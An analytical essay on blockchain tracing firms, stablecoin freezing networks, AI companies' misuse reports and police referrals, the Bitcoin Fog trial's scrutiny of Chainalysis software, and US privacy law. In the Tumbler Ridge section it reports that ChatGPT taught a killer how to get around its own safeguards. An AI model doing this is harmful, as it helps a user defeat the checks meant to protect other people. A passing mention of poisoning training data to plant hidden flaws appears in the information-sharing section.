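US agencies started buying Chainalysis' products in 2015. By early 2020, CoinDesk had counted at least $10 million in purchases by ten federal agencies, for training as well as software. The tax agency, the IRS, has also paid for research. In 2020 it offered Chainalysis and another company, Integra FEC, up to $625,000 each to develop ways of tracing Monero.

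Marrinan (2025), in *Blockchain*, put seizures by Britain, the United States and their partners at more than $22 billion over about three months of 2025. About $15 billion of that came from the case against Chen Zhi, whose company the authorities accused of running scam compounds in Cambodia. Tracing firms helped build this field, but they don't deserve credit for the whole total, because these investigations also rely on informants, searches and ordinary police work.

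Staff move between the agencies and the firms. Elizabeth Bisbee, the Chainalysis witness in the Bitcoin Fog case, had worked for the Drug Enforcement Administration. Ari Redbord of TRM Labs and Linda Lacewell, the chief legal officer of the exchange OKX, had been federal prosecutors. These moves make cooperation easier because the firms know what evidence a prosecutor needs. They also mean that agencies often buy from their former colleagues and judge their work.

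In the Basel Institute on Governance's *Smarter blockchain investigations*, Vincent Danjean, who runs a technology laboratory at INTERPOL, argues that following money to an exchange by hand is too slow for the growing number of cases. Victims report to their local police, so several forces can investigate the same gang without knowing it. He wants police to be able to compare addresses across borders and rely less on particular tools, and he wants the methods independently tested. Comparing addresses will presumably be harder for forces that keep their findings in different firms' software.

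### Welcome to Video

The best-known joint operation shut down Welcome to Video, a South Korean website that sold videos of child sexual abuse. Police seized the server in March 2018, and the US Department of Justice announced the takedown in October 2019.

1. The site opened in 2015 on Tor, a network that hides where a website is hosted. Users paid in bitcoin, and the site gave each of them a separate payment address.
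2. In 2017 IRS investigators used Chainalysis' software to examine the payments. The software linked the separate addresses through co-spends and showed thousands of payments going to one service.
3. Many payers had sent bitcoin from ordinary exchanges, so the investigators could subpoena their names.
4. The investigators found the server by a simpler route. The code of the site's own web pages exposed an IP address, which led to the home of Jong Woo Son, who was then about 21.
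5. South Korean police arrested Son in March 2018, with American and British officers taking part. They seized about eight terabytes of video.
6. Investigators sent leads to 38 countries. By October 2019 police had arrested 337 people and rescued at least 23 children.

The site had received only about $370,000 in bitcoin, in at least 7,300 transactions. A bank might never have noticed such small payments, but the ledger recorded all of them. A payment alone showed only that someone's exchange account had sent money to the site. The seized server provided stronger evidence because investigators could compare the payments with each user's downloads.

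Chris Janczewski, the IRS agent who led the case, later became head of investigations at TRM Labs.

### Freezing money within hours

About two years passed between the first trace of Welcome to Video and the announcement. Stolen money can leave an exchange in minutes, so firms have built systems to stop it before police have a suspect.

An issuer can freeze a stablecoin because the coin runs on a program that the issuer controls. Tether, which issues the largest one, can add an address to a blacklist, and the program then refuses any transfer from it. Nobody can do this to bitcoin, and an exchange can freeze bitcoin only after it arrives there.

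TRM Labs (2025) launched the Beacon Network in August 2025 to alert exchanges when suspect money reaches them. Approved investigators, including police officers, security researchers and some member companies, flag an address. TRM's software then automatically traces the money and labels related wallets. If the money reaches a member exchange, the exchange gets an instant alert and can hold the deposit while it investigates. The founding members included Coinbase, Binance, PayPal and Kraken. Basic membership is free for exchanges and police, but members in a higher tier can see every flagged address and its history.

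Alerts shared this fast also spread mistakes, and a wrong flag can hold up an innocent person's money at many companies at once.

The published results are modest compared with the $47 billion or more that TRM Labs estimates people have sent to fraud-related addresses since 2023. The company's *What is Beacon Network?* describes one case in which the network helped freeze $1.5 million and another in which it located $800,000 for return to victims. These are the company's own examples, not a total.

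The T3 Financial Crime Unit reports much larger sums. Tether, TRM Labs and TRON, the blockchain on which much of Tether's currency circulates, set it up in September 2024. FXStreet's *T3 financial crime unit, backed by Tron, Tether, TRM labs* (2025) reported $300 million frozen by the end of October 2025, and TRON DAO's *$450 Million Frozen And Counting* (2026) put the total at $450 million in May 2026. The average was roughly $22 million a month in both periods, so the unit seems to be working at a steady pace.

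Unchained repeats the unit's claim that it intercepted 43.9% more in 2025 than in 2024. The unit existed for only about four months of 2024, so if the comparison covers only its own work, the amount it intercepted per month fell by about half.

The unit has sometimes frozen money within 24 hours, which can be fast enough when a scam's operators cash out slowly. It would have been too slow in the Binance theft, where the attacker got rid of the stablecoins within minutes.

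All of these totals come from the companies involved. They cover frozen money, which may not have been returned to victims or found by a court to be criminal.

### What AI companies pass on

An AI provider that finds misuse can ban the accounts without asking anyone. OpenAI reported in October 2025 that it had disrupted more than 40 networks since February 2024 and had shared what it learned with partners "where appropriate". Anthropic wrote in September 2026 that it had passed intelligence to authorities and "industry partners", with the same qualification. Neither company listed who received what, so outsiders can't tell whether the partners were rival AI companies, security firms or social networks, or whether they acted on the information.

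Publishing findings, unlike sharing them privately, lets outsiders check them. OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026) describes how the company banned accounts that promoted the International Burke Institute, a supposed community of experts based in Israel. OpenAI's investigators began with AI-generated social media posts and found a website of copied and misattributed academic work, with an index of national "sovereignty" that rated Russia favorably. Any journalist or social network can now look for the institute's material, though the operators can also read how OpenAI caught them.

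Publication may be the only useful option when the suspects are police, because reporting them to the local police would not help. Reuters' *From dating scams to fake lawyers* (2026) reports that OpenAI banned accounts linked to Chinese law enforcement, romance scammers and a smear campaign against Japan's prime minister.

AI companies can also share information with each other through the Frontier Model Forum, which Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded in 2023. In March 2025 it announced that its members had agreed to exchange information about vulnerabilities, threats and worrying capabilities in advanced models. No member has described an equivalent of the Beacon Network for AI accounts, in which one company's ban would trigger an alert at the others.

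Banks have more formal arrangements for sharing information. Many American industries have an information sharing and analysis centre, through which competitors warn each other about attacks. Section 314(b) of the USA PATRIOT Act also protects banks from lawsuits when they tell each other which customers they suspect of money laundering. AI companies appear to have no similar protection when they share the names of users they suspect of misuse.

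In July 2025, the Trump administration's AI Action Plan proposed an information sharing centre for AI under the Department of Homeland Security. The centre evidently didn't exist when Banerjee and Aarne recommended in *AI Integrity* (2026) that the department establish one. They want AI developers and national security agencies to warn each other about attackers who tamper with models, for example by planting text in the training data that gives a model a hidden flaw. A centre built for that purpose might do little about criminals who sign up as customers.

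### When a provider calls the police

American law does require a provider that finds apparent child sexual abuse material on its service to report it to the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children, which passes reports to the police. OpenAI's *Trust & transparency* lists 126,597 such reports for the first half of 2026. The number of offenders is smaller, because OpenAI can file several reports about one user.

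Governments can also request data about users. They made 794 requests to OpenAI in the first half of 2026, compared with 309 in the six months before. In that earlier period, OpenAI disclosed data in response to 146 of 224 requests for account details, 62 of 75 requests for content, and 1 of 10 emergency requests.

For threats of violence, by contrast, each company sets its own policy on when to tell the police, as the law professor Emily Laidlaw explained in The Canadian Press' *Why forcing AI firms to report online threats may not be simple* (2026). She was speaking two weeks after the shooting in Tumbler Ridge, a small town in British Columbia. On February 10, 2026, according to DW, an 18-year-old killed her mother and stepbrother at home, then five children and a teacher at a school, and then herself.

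OpenAI had banned the shooter's ChatGPT account in June 2025. Its vice president of global policy, O'Leary (2026), explained the decision in a letter to Canada's AI minister. An automated system had flagged the account, and human reviewers considered whether to contact the police. They decided not to because they found no "credible and imminent planning", which was the company's threshold for a referral. OpenAI contacted the Canadian police only after the shooting.

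O'Leary also disclosed that the killer had a second account. OpenAI had a system for catching banned users who return, but it missed her, and the company found the account only after her name became public. Outsiders rarely learn of these failures because they rarely find out who owns which accounts.

OpenAI's new rules no longer require a user to mention a target, a method and a time before the company considers a threat serious, and mental health and behavioural experts now help judge difficult cases. O'Leary wrote that OpenAI would have referred the account under these rules. She also promised direct contacts with Canadian police and better detection of banned users who come back.

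Some of these changes came before the shooting, since O'Leary dated the work with experts to "several months ago". OpenAI could therefore have applied its new criteria to accounts it had already banned, if it still had the conversations. This might have alerted the police to the June account in time, though O'Leary didn't mention such a review.

OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (April 2026) sets out the current procedure. Software flags a conversation, and a trained reviewer reads it in context. Serious cases get a more detailed investigation, and OpenAI notifies the police if it finds an imminent and credible risk to others. It discloses most bans for violence only to the user.

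In October OpenAI said it had made more than 200 referrals between July and September, or about two a day. Rijo (2026) points out in *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026* that the company didn't give the countries, the number of arrests or a figure for any earlier quarter. Without these, nobody can tell how many referrals were justified or whether the new rules led to more of them. OpenAI has promised a safety report every six months from early 2027 but hasn't committed to including such figures.

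Anthropic's privacy policy lets it give the police personal data when it believes in good faith that this is reasonably necessary to prevent serious harm. *'You are never truly anonymous'* (Constantin, 2026) describes a Florida case. On September 26 a woman allegedly told Claude that she would "shoot up" the local sheriff's office, and the next day she wrote that she had a new gun. Anthropic's software flagged the messages, its reviewers reported them, and deputies arrested her at home. Prosecutors charged her with a felony. The sheriff said she had described using AI like a "diary".

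The company moved more slowly when the threat was against its own chief executive, Dario Amodei. In *Claude Can't Report You, but Someone at Anthropic Can*, Brinsa (2026) writes that a user claimed on a Friday in August to have bought a rifle and named Amodei as his target. Anthropic told the San Francisco police the following Tuesday morning. The man said he had been joking, and by early September police had not arrested him. Brinsa complains that Anthropic hasn't published its threshold for reporting users, how quickly it acts, or what happens to conversations that fall just short, but doesn't object to either report.

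### Should reporting be compulsory?

British Columbia and a local school board sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, in September 2026 over the decision not to call the police. Sharma (2026) reports in *B.C. sues OpenAI* that the eight claims are under California law and centre on a duty to warn, which no court has applied to an AI company. California's best-known precedent is a 1976 ruling by its supreme court that a therapist who learns that a patient is dangerous may have to take steps to protect the intended victim. Unlike a therapist, who knows the patient, OpenAI had only an account and its conversations.

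Canada's government has not so far chosen to make reporting to the police compulsory. Its Bill C-34, introduced in June 2026, would give chatbot companies a duty to act responsibly. According to Fraser Valley Today's *B.C. welcomes online safety bill, despite shortfalls, AG Niki Sharma says* (2026), British Columbia's attorney general complained that the bill wouldn't make them report violent content to the police.

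*Should AI Companies Be Compelled to Report Violent Threats?*, from the Canadian think tank CIGI, presents the case against a reporting requirement. AI companies see fragments of language without the facts needed to interpret them. In Tumbler Ridge, the police already knew about the shooter's mental health crises and the guns in her home, while OpenAI had only the chats. Companies that feared punishment for missing a threat would also report anything doubtful, and the police would have to sort through it.

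The first point also supports reporting, because each side held information that the other lacked. The police might have treated a warning about a household they already knew very differently from one about a stranger. But the second point is strong, as suspicious activity reports show. Banks face penalties for reporting too little and almost none for reporting too much, and American financial institutions filed about 4.6 million reports in the 2023 fiscal year.

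AI companies could produce a similar flood of reports. If one user in 10,000 (an invented figure) wrote something alarming each year, a company with a billion users would send the police 100,000 reports, compared with about 800 a year at OpenAI's current pace. A narrower duty to report might work better. It could cover only accounts that human reviewers had already banned for planning violence, and require the company to publish how many it referred and what came of the referrals.

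### Who gains from a finding

Tracing firms sell findings about people who are rarely their customers, so a firm loses little by accusing someone wrongly unless a court or a buyer notices. Police want suspects and banks want protection from fines, so neither has much reason to complain about an extra flag. The easiest mistake for a firm is therefore to claim too much, as Chainalysis did when it advertised its best error rate alongside its best coverage.

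Tether and TRON, which run freezing schemes, also have an interest in the figures they publish. They report how much criminal money they have stopped in Tether's currency and on TRON's blockchain, and they would like regulators to see both as well policed. Their totals don't include an estimate of how much got through.

An AI provider earns money from the people it investigates, so banning them reduces its revenue. Describing their conversations in public also reminds other users that staff may read theirs. But threat reports are good publicity. Anthropic wrote in September that none of its misuse cases involved its Fable or Mythos models, except one case of distillation, and it credited safeguards that make the models less useful to hackers. The safeguards may well work, but Anthropic could count only the misuse it had detected, and far fewer people had access to Mythos than to its older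 models.

Providers have the most to lose when an investigation concerns their own product. O'Leary's letter explained why OpenAI didn't call the police before Tumbler Ridge but didn't mention what ChatGPT had told the killer. An American journalist later made some of the conversations public. Vennavally-Rao (2026), in *Ottawa says Tumbler Ridge ChatGPT report raises 'serious questions' about OpenAI*, reports that ChatGPT had taught the killer how to get around its safeguards, and that the journalist was still waiting for answers from OpenAI.

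OpenAI told the FBI about a farmer in Brazil who had allegedly spent two months discussing with ChatGPT plans to kill his eight-year-old son and attack police officers, and the FBI told the Brazilian authorities. Police held him for 54 days before a court released him with an electronic tag. His lawyer, who denies the accusation, says OpenAI handed over the man's messages but not ChatGPT's replies. If so, investigators couldn't see whether the chatbot had discouraged him, played along with a story or suggested the next step.

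Providers may also accuse their competitors. Anthropic's report lists distillation as one of seven areas of harm, alongside biological misuse and weapons development, although the most obvious victim of distillation is Anthropic itself. The company also had a stake in the case of the threat against Amodei, where it was the target and the main witness, and held the evidence.

Police could fairly easily reduce one of these conflicts by asking for the whole conversation, including the model's replies, whenever a provider refers a user to them. The provider has the replies as long as the log exists, and a judge could limit how much of the user's other history it hands over.

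## Defending an attribution in court

Tracing firms and AI companies seldom have to defend a finding against a challenge in court, because most American defendants plead guilty and many suspects live beyond the reach of American courts. The main test of private blockchain attribution is *United States v. Sterlingov*, in which a man accused of running the mixer Bitcoin Fog spent months challenging Chainalysis' software.

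### How investigators named the operator

Bitcoin Fog ran on Tor from 2011 to 2021. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Bitcoin Fog Operator Convicted of Money Laundering Conspiracy* reports that it moved 1.2 million bitcoins, worth about $400 million. An early ruling in the case, summarised in Midpage's *United States v. Sterlingov* (2021), gives a lower value of about $335 million, of which about $78 million, or roughly 23%, was in direct transactions with darknet markets such as Silk Road. The rest may have been legitimate or come indirectly from criminals.

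Federal agents arrested Roman Sterlingov, a Swedish and Russian citizen, at Los Angeles airport in April 2021. Investigators had several reasons to think he had launched and run the mixer under a pseudonym. They traced the payment for the service's web domain to him through several layers of transactions. Google's account recovery data, the backup contact details that let people back into a locked account, also pointed to him, as did small payments from his Mt. Gox account that looked like tests of a new service. Money Laundering News' *Blockchain Analysis and Related Expert Testimony Admissible in Criminal Trial* (2024) also lists forum posts, comparisons of IP addresses and material in Sterlingov's possession as evidence.

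Sterlingov said he had only been a customer. He agreed that Reactor, Chainalysis' tracing software, had correctly linked his accounts to Bitcoin Fog, but any customer's accounts would show such links. The test payments were more damaging, because customers rarely test a service before it opens. Matching IP addresses are weak evidence on their own, but Google's and Mt. Gox's records were separate, so a coincidence in one would not have made a coincidence in the other more likely.

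The prosecution used Reactor mainly to identify the mixer's addresses. The software attributed more than 900,000 addresses to Bitcoin Fog, and the government's experts used them to estimate how much money had moved between the mixer and darknet markets. In a 2023 ruling excerpted by The Volokh Conspiracy, Judge Randolph Moss noted that both sides seemed to agree that the finer details of Chainalysis' behavioural rules had no bearing on whether Sterlingov ran the service. The amount of darknet money mattered because it might show that the operator knew what the mixer was for.

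### A rival calls the method reckless

The defence's main expert on tracing was Jonelle Still, director of investigations at CipherTrace, a competitor of Chainalysis. According to Bitcoin Magazine's *Chainalysis the Theranos of Blockchain Forensics*, Still's report described using behavioural clustering, Chainalysis' rules for individual services, as "reckless".

According to *When blockchain analytics meet the 'Daubert' test* (Schwinger, 2024), Still called the co-spend clustering heuristic "highly reliable" and the behavioural one "error-prone". Behavioural rules rely on similarities between transactions, not on signatures.

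Moss doubted this criticism because CipherTrace was developing its own version of the behavioural method. CipherTrace evidently thought the method could work and had a commercial reason to criticise its rival's version. But a company building such a tool is also well placed to know how it fails. Still's testimony helped Sterlingov less on the facts of the case, because Still seemed to concede that a substantial part of Bitcoin Fog's business came from darknet customers.

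### Judge Moss's ruling

The defence called Reactor "junk science" and wanted Moss to exclude all testimony that relied on it. He heard the experts in the summer of 2023 and gave his full written reasons on February 29, 2024, twelve days before the verdict.

Federal Rule of Evidence 702 requires expert testimony to come from reliable methods, reliably applied. Since December 2023, it has explicitly required the side offering the expert to show that the testimony more likely than not meets this standard. Judges usually also consider four factors from *Daubert*, a 1993 Supreme Court case: whether the method can be tested, whether it has been peer reviewed, how often it errs, and whether the relevant scientific community accepts it. These factors are a guide, so testimony can be admitted even if the method fails one of them.

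The government's strongest point was that Reactor's results could be tested. Moss observed that anyone could check a cluster with the public ledger, "a pad of paper, a pencil, and hours of work". Experts on both sides had largely reproduced Reactor's results, and CipherTrace's software had given similar but slightly different ones. This is good evidence that Reactor applied its rules correctly, but weaker evidence that the rules are right, because two tools that both use co-spend will make many of the same mistakes.

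Reactor had never been peer reviewed. CoinDesk reported that Elizabeth Bisbee, the Chainalysis witness, knew of no published paper attesting to its accuracy. Moss relied instead on the academic support for co-spend, and thought that rules written for one service did not suit journal review. Sterlingov's side had a fair complaint, because the published research supported the rule that Still accepted but did little to support the one that Still attacked.

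Chainalysis had no error rate either. It had not recorded its false positives or false negatives and, by CoinDesk's account, judged Reactor's accuracy by customer feedback. Moss accepted other evidence instead. Bisbee testified that she knew of no false positives and that Reactor tended to leave out uncertain addresses. Luke Scholl, an FBI analyst, said that exchanges' replies to subpoenas regularly confirmed Reactor's labels. Those replies support its labels for exchanges but not for mixers, which don't answer subpoenas.

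The FBI had also sent undercover payments through Bitcoin Fog and worked out by hand that five addresses belonged to it. Reactor had identified four of them. All five were genuine Bitcoin Fog addresses, so the test measured Reactor's coverage but could not have revealed a false positive. It also used only five addresses, and a tool that found just 40% of the mixer's addresses would still identify at least four out of five about 9% of the time.

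The closest thing to an error rate came from a confidential defendant cooperating with the government, whose review of addresses clustered by Reactor produced an accuracy figure of 99.9146%. The four decimal places don't imply a large review, since one wrong address in 1,171 gives the same figure as 100 in 117,100. At that rate, about 770 of the 900,000 addresses in the Bitcoin Fog cluster would be wrong. The figure also fits poorly with Bisbee's testimony that she knew of no false positives, unless the remaining addresses were ones the defendant could not place. Cooperating defendants usually hope for a shorter sentence, which gives them a reason to agree with the government's list.

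The figure measures precision and leaves out the addresses that Reactor missed. The independent study of three seized services, published the following year, found similar precision but very uneven coverage.

As evidence of acceptance, Moss cited the wide use of blockchain tracing by police and businesses, and Chainalysis' reputation as an industry standard. This is his least convincing finding, because *Daubert* refers to acceptance among scientists. Banks and police buy tracing software because they need to trace money, and most of them cannot check its labels.

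Moss concluded that the software "easily clears the threshold for reliability". The threshold is low, and the defence could still attack Reactor in front of the jury. But the committee that drafted the 2023 amendment wrote that judges should, where possible, get an estimate of the error rate. A company that had attributed more than 900,000 addresses in one case could have produced a better estimate than this.

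Other courts have considered blockchain experts more briefly. In 2024, a federal appeals court in Boston upheld the use of a CipherTrace investigator as a prosecution witness because of her long experience with such investigations, although she had no computer science degree. In a case against the cryptocurrency company Terraform Labs, a New York judge excluded an expert who could not name any tool he had used to review blockchain transactions. Both decisions depended largely on the witness's experience, which is much easier for a judge to assess than a clustering rule.

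### Source code and secret rules

Sterlingov's lawyers also wanted Reactor's source code. Moss rejected their first subpoena as too broad in June 2023 and told them to find an expert who could write down what to look for and how. In September, about a week before the trial was then due to start, they requested "Chainalysis source code, broadly" and proposed that Bryan Bishop, a software developer, read it.

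Chainalysis replied that the code was a trade secret and that Bishop was unqualified and hostile to the company. Much of its filing is about his plans for genetically modified babies, and the company also objected that he types fast and might copy the code. Its better argument was that the defence did not need the code because Chainalysis was already providing an address-by-address list of rules.

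In August, Moss had already told the government to obtain the specific assumptions in the behavioural rules, an explanation of how Reactor dealt with CoinJoins, and a list of any manual changes. The defence never got the source code, but the rules were probably more useful for testing a cluster. Source code might reveal a programming mistake that a written description would hide, but rerunning the rules and getting different addresses would reveal it too.

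The parties next disputed who could read the rules. On November 30, 2023, Moss limited the most detailed version to Sterlingov's lawyers and to experts who signed a protective order, so Sterlingov could not see it. Moss compared the rules to knowing that one gang of bank robbers always opens an account within 48 hours of a robbery and another within 24. If the gangs learned that investigators knew this, they would change their habits. The government told him that Chainalysis still used the rules in serious criminal and national security cases.

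Under the order, Sterlingov could still read the general description of the method. His lawyers could not name anything in the restricted material that he personally needed to see, and the government did not plan to use that material as evidence against him. The same restriction would be harder to justify if a case depended on facts that only the defendant knew, such as whether two accounts had ever been his.

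Some critics find this much secrecy alarming. TFTC's *Justice in the Shadows* compares tracing firms with the companies that sold DNA tests to prosecutors in the 1980s. One of those companies, Lifecodes, advertised its tests as "exquisitely accurate", but in a 1989 New York murder case, experts for both sides examined its data together and agreed that it was not reliable enough to use. DNA testing became trustworthy partly because outsiders could see the raw data and argue about it.

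### The verdict and the appeal

The jury convicted Sterlingov on March 12, 2024, of money laundering conspiracy, money laundering and running an unlicensed money transmitting business under both federal and local law. He received 150 months in prison, according to *Operator of 'Bitcoin Fog' Sentenced to More Than 12 Years in Prison* from the U.S. Attorney's Office, District of Columbia. The court also ordered him to forfeit $395,563,025.39, close to the government's estimate of everything the mixer had moved. The size of the cluster therefore seems to have mattered a good deal to the penalty, though it was little evidence of who ran the service.

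The operator of Bitcoin Fog, a cryptocurrency mixer, argued on appeal mainly that prosecutors had not tied him to any crime in Washington, where they tried him, and that they had relied on circumstantial forensic evidence to link him to the mixer's criminal customers (Keely, 2025, *Bitcoin Fog Operator Fights Conviction Over Venue, Evidence*). Most of the May 2026 hearing concerned the first argument, and Dreid (2026), in *DC Circ. Asks Why Gov't Used 'Toxic' Detail In Crypto Trial*, thought the judges seemed undecided.

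The D.C. Circuit upheld Sterlingov's conviction on September 25, 2026 (No. 24-3161). Law360's *DC Circ. Backs Bitcoin Fog Crypto Mixer Conviction* reports that the court found the connection to Washington adequate and the forensic evidence linking him to Bitcoin Fog sufficiently reliable. Appeals courts normally overturn a decision to admit an expert only if the trial judge abused their discretion, so the judgment doesn't establish that every address in the cluster belonged there. It will still make Reactor harder to keep out of other American trials.

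### What an AI provider could offer

If prosecutors charged someone with running 16 AI accounts used in a series of break-ins, and relied on the provider's own finding that the accounts were linked, much of what persuaded Moss would be missing.

| Support for Reactor in *Sterlingov* | Would an AI provider's attribution have it? |
|---|---|
| Anyone could recheck the transactions | No, only people whom the provider or a court lets see the logs |
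| A rival firm's software gave similar results | No, because rivals don't hold the same logs |
| Published research on the main rule | Very little, since providers keep their linking rules private |
| Undercover payments | Yes, investigators could open test accounts |
| Records from a cooperating insider | Sometimes, for instance from the operator of a relay |
| Wide use by police and banks | No, each provider has its own methods |
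| Evidence from outside the tool | Yes, such as seized laptops, card payments and published posts |

The second row has a partial exception. Amazon or Google could confirm that Anthropic had not altered requests retained in their own clouds, but neither would have independently analyzed who was behind the accounts.

The logs would probably be easy to admit. American courts accept records that a business keeps in the ordinary course of its work, and since 2017 a qualified person has been able to vouch for machine-generated records with a written certificate. A defendant's own messages aren't hearsay, as long as the jury has reason to believe the defendant wrote them. But the claim that 16 accounts have one operator is an inference from the logs. Expert testimony to that effect would have to satisfy Rule 702, and the defence could question every step of the inference.

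The Constitution gives criminal defendants the right to confront the witnesses against them, and in *Smith v. Arizona* (2024) the Supreme Court limited prosecutors' ability to have one analyst present the findings of another who doesn't testify. A threat report that an AI company wrote to help a prosecution would very likely raise the same problem, so someone who did the analysis would have to testify and explain what "high confidence" meant.

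An AI provider would also find secrecy much harder to defend. Chainalysis could keep its code private because it had disclosed its rules and the ledger was public. An AI provider has the same worry about criminals learning its rules, and a protective order like Moss's would address it reasonably well. But the defence's expert would need the logs as well as the rules in order to test the attribution.

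Even the logs of the 16 accounts would not be enough to judge the strength of the link, which depends on how many other accounts share the same features. A blockchain expert can make this kind of count from public data. With AI accounts, it requires searching other users' records, so a court would probably have to order the provider to run the search and report only the count. The provider would then be checking its own work, though a neutral expert could watch.

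Another difficulty is that an AI provider may delete its records before a trial. The prosecution traced payments from 2011 at a trial in 2024, and the defence could examine the same transactions. Anthropic normally keeps even flagged requests for no more than two years. American police can ask a communications provider to preserve a suspect's records for 90 days and renew the request once while they seek a court order, but nobody preserves the records of the unrelated accounts that the defence would want for comparison. A provider that expects its attribution to end up in court should save its comparison with those accounts when it makes the link.

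### A proposed rule for machine-generated evidence

Rule 702 applies to witnesses, so it is not entirely clear what happens when prosecutors offer a program's output with no expert to explain it. The federal courts' rules committee published a proposed Rule 707 in August 2025 to address this and took comments until February 2026. The proposed rule would apply Rule 702's reliability standard to machine-generated evidence that would count as expert testimony if a person gave it, but would exempt the output of simple scientific instruments. Because of the timetable for changing federal rules, Rule 707 could not take effect before December 2027.

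The proposed rule would have made no difference to Sterlingov, since Scholl and Bisbee both testified. It would matter if prosecutors tried to use an AI provider's automated risk score, or its software's finding that two accounts had the same owner, with only a certificate from the records department. They would then have to show that the software was reliable, which would require error rates that providers don't publish.

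### AI chats as evidence so far

Prosecutors have begun to use AI conversations, mostly to show what a known suspect was thinking. In October 2025 federal prosecutors charged Jonathan Rinderknecht with starting a fire that later became the Palisades Fire in Los Angeles. Their complaint cited an image of a burning forest and a fleeing crowd that he had generated with ChatGPT months earlier. It also cited a question he asked ChatGPT on the night he allegedly set the fire, about whether someone is at fault for a fire caused by their cigarettes. Prosecutors used the chats to suggest his state of mind, while his phone's location and his emergency calls placed him near the fire.

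In February 2026, Judge Jed Rakoff ruled that prosecutors could use material that Bradley Heppner, a businessman facing fraud charges in New York, had prepared with Claude about his own defence. The FBI had found it on devices seized from him. Rakoff rejected the claim of privilege because Claude is not a lawyer and Anthropic's privacy policy had warned users that the company might disclose their conversations to the authorities. Nobody had to establish who had typed the prompts, because Heppner's side claimed them as his.

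The case of the Florida woman whom Anthropic reported for allegedly threatening a sheriff's office is closer to an attribution case, since the police started with an account and had to find a person. Judging by what she reportedly told them, she didn't deny that the account was hers. If a defendant did deny it, and the provider had linked them to the account only by its own private rules, those rules would face the kind of test that Reactor faced in *Sterlingov*.

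## Protecting people who are watched or wrongly flagged

Roman Sterlingov could challenge Chainalysis' software because prosecutors had charged him with a crime. Most people whose payments or conversations a company examines never face charges, and many never learn that anyone looked. These examinations can expose the private affairs of people nobody suspects and cause innocent people to lose their money or accounts. The two harms need different remedies. A stricter warrant rule would keep more records from the police, but it would not help a customer whose exchange had frozen their savings by mistake.

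### Bank records and Bitcoin

The Fourth Amendment to the US Constitution bars the government from unreasonable searches. Police usually need a warrant, which a judge should grant only if there is probable cause, meaning good reason to expect evidence of a crime. The amendment doesn't restrict private companies, so a tracing firm can analyse everybody's payments without suspecting anyone, and the police can buy its findings.

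People also lose much of this protection when they give information to a company. In *United States v. Miller* (1976), the Supreme Court ruled that a bank customer had no reasonable expectation of privacy in the cheques and deposit slips his bank kept, because he had handed them over voluntarily. In 1979 the court ruled the same way on the telephone numbers a person dials. This rule, known as the third-party doctrine, lets investigators demand such records with a subpoena, without showing probable cause.

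The Fifth Circuit's *United States v. Gratkowski* (2020) was the first federal appeals decision to apply the doctrine to Bitcoin. Federal agents investigating a child-abuse website used an outside service to identify a cluster of the site's Bitcoin addresses. They then subpoenaed the exchange Coinbase for information about every customer who had sent bitcoin to the cluster. Richard Gratkowski was one of those customers, and the agents used Coinbase's response to get a warrant to search his house, where they found illegal material.

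Gratkowski argued that the agents had needed a warrant much earlier, both to analyse his transactions and to ask Coinbase about them. The judges disagreed, reasoning that the ledger contains only amounts and addresses, that sending bitcoin takes a deliberate act, and that it is well known that anyone can read the record. They added that Coinbase keeps the same kind of records as a bank and, like a bank, is subject to the Bank Secrecy Act.

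As a result, no judge had to ask whether the cluster was accurate before Coinbase handed over customers' names. If the software had wrongly grouped an ordinary shop's addresses with the website's, Coinbase would have disclosed the shop's customers too. A judge did approve the search of Gratkowski's house, but only after Coinbase had disclosed all the names.

### Harper and the 14,355 accounts

The dispute over James Harper's records involved many more people and no suspicious cluster. The Department of Justice's *Brief for the Respondents in Opposition* (2025) explains why the IRS became interested in Coinbase. The exchange reported 5.9 million customers by 2017, but only 800 to 900 Americans a year had declared bitcoin sales on electronic tax forms for 2013 to 2015.

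In 2016 the IRS got a court's permission to send Coinbase a "John Doe" summons, which demands records about people the agency can't yet name. The agency has to show that an identifiable group may have broken tax law and that it can't readily get the information elsewhere, but it doesn't need probable cause. The IRS first asked for records on every American customer who had made a transaction from 2013 through 2015. When Coinbase refused, the IRS narrowed its demand to 14,355 accounts with at least $20,000 of one kind of transaction in a year. A judge then removed several categories of records from the demand, including correspondence and identity-check files.

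Harper says he had reported all his bitcoin income properly. In 2019 the IRS wrote that he might not have, and he sued to make the agency return or destroy his records. The First Circuit ruled against him in *Harper v. Werfel* (2024), treating Coinbase's files as bank records under *Miller*. On June 30, 2025, the Supreme Court declined without explanation to hear his appeal (InvestmentNews, *Supreme Court slaps down challenge to IRS summons for Coinbase user data*, 2025). The ruling against him therefore stands, but the Supreme Court hasn't decided the question.

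Privacy advocates' best argument is that once an agency connects a name to a Bitcoin address, it can look up all the address's past and future transactions without asking anyone again, whereas a subpoena for bank statements produces only those statements. The First Circuit agreed that the summons was reasonably likely to have this effect, but said that people who publish their transactions, even under a pseudonym, can't reasonably expect more privacy than people who leave their records with a bank. Harper could also have traded directly with other people instead of using an exchange.

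The reply is convincing about the transactions, which Harper chose to put on a public ledger, but less convincing about his name, because Coinbase's files, not the ledger, connected him to his addresses. That link is far more useful to an investigator than a cancelled cheque. Courts could leave the ledger open to everyone but require a judge's approval before an agency collects names in bulk. This would not have helped Harper much, since a judge had approved the IRS summons.

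The Supreme Court narrowed the third-party doctrine in *Chatrie v. United States* (2026). Police looking for a bank robber had obtained a warrant that made Google identify phones near the scene. The justices ruled that getting phone-location data from Google is a search, even if the data covers only two hours. They reasoned that this data reveals far more than bank records or dialled numbers do, and that people who carry phones don't really choose to share it. Because the court relied on that contrast, *Gratkowski* and *Harper* are probably still good law.

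### From a risk score to a frozen account

In an invented example, a screening tool reports that 12% of a customer's deposit came from a hacked company, and the exchange's software automatically locks any deposit where that share is above 10%. An employee then reviews the alert and may release the money, ask where it came from, or close the account and report the customer to the government.

Whether an exchange freezes a deposit depends on settings the customer can't see, such as which sources the tracing firm flags, how it divides mixed money and where the exchange sets its limit. One exchange may therefore accept a deposit that another freezes.

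Exchanges seldom tell customers why they were flagged. They are forbidden to tell a customer about a suspicious activity report, and although the ban doesn't cover every fact about the transaction, saying nothing is the safest way to comply. The exchange may not know much anyway if the tracing firm doesn't share its evidence for tagging an address.

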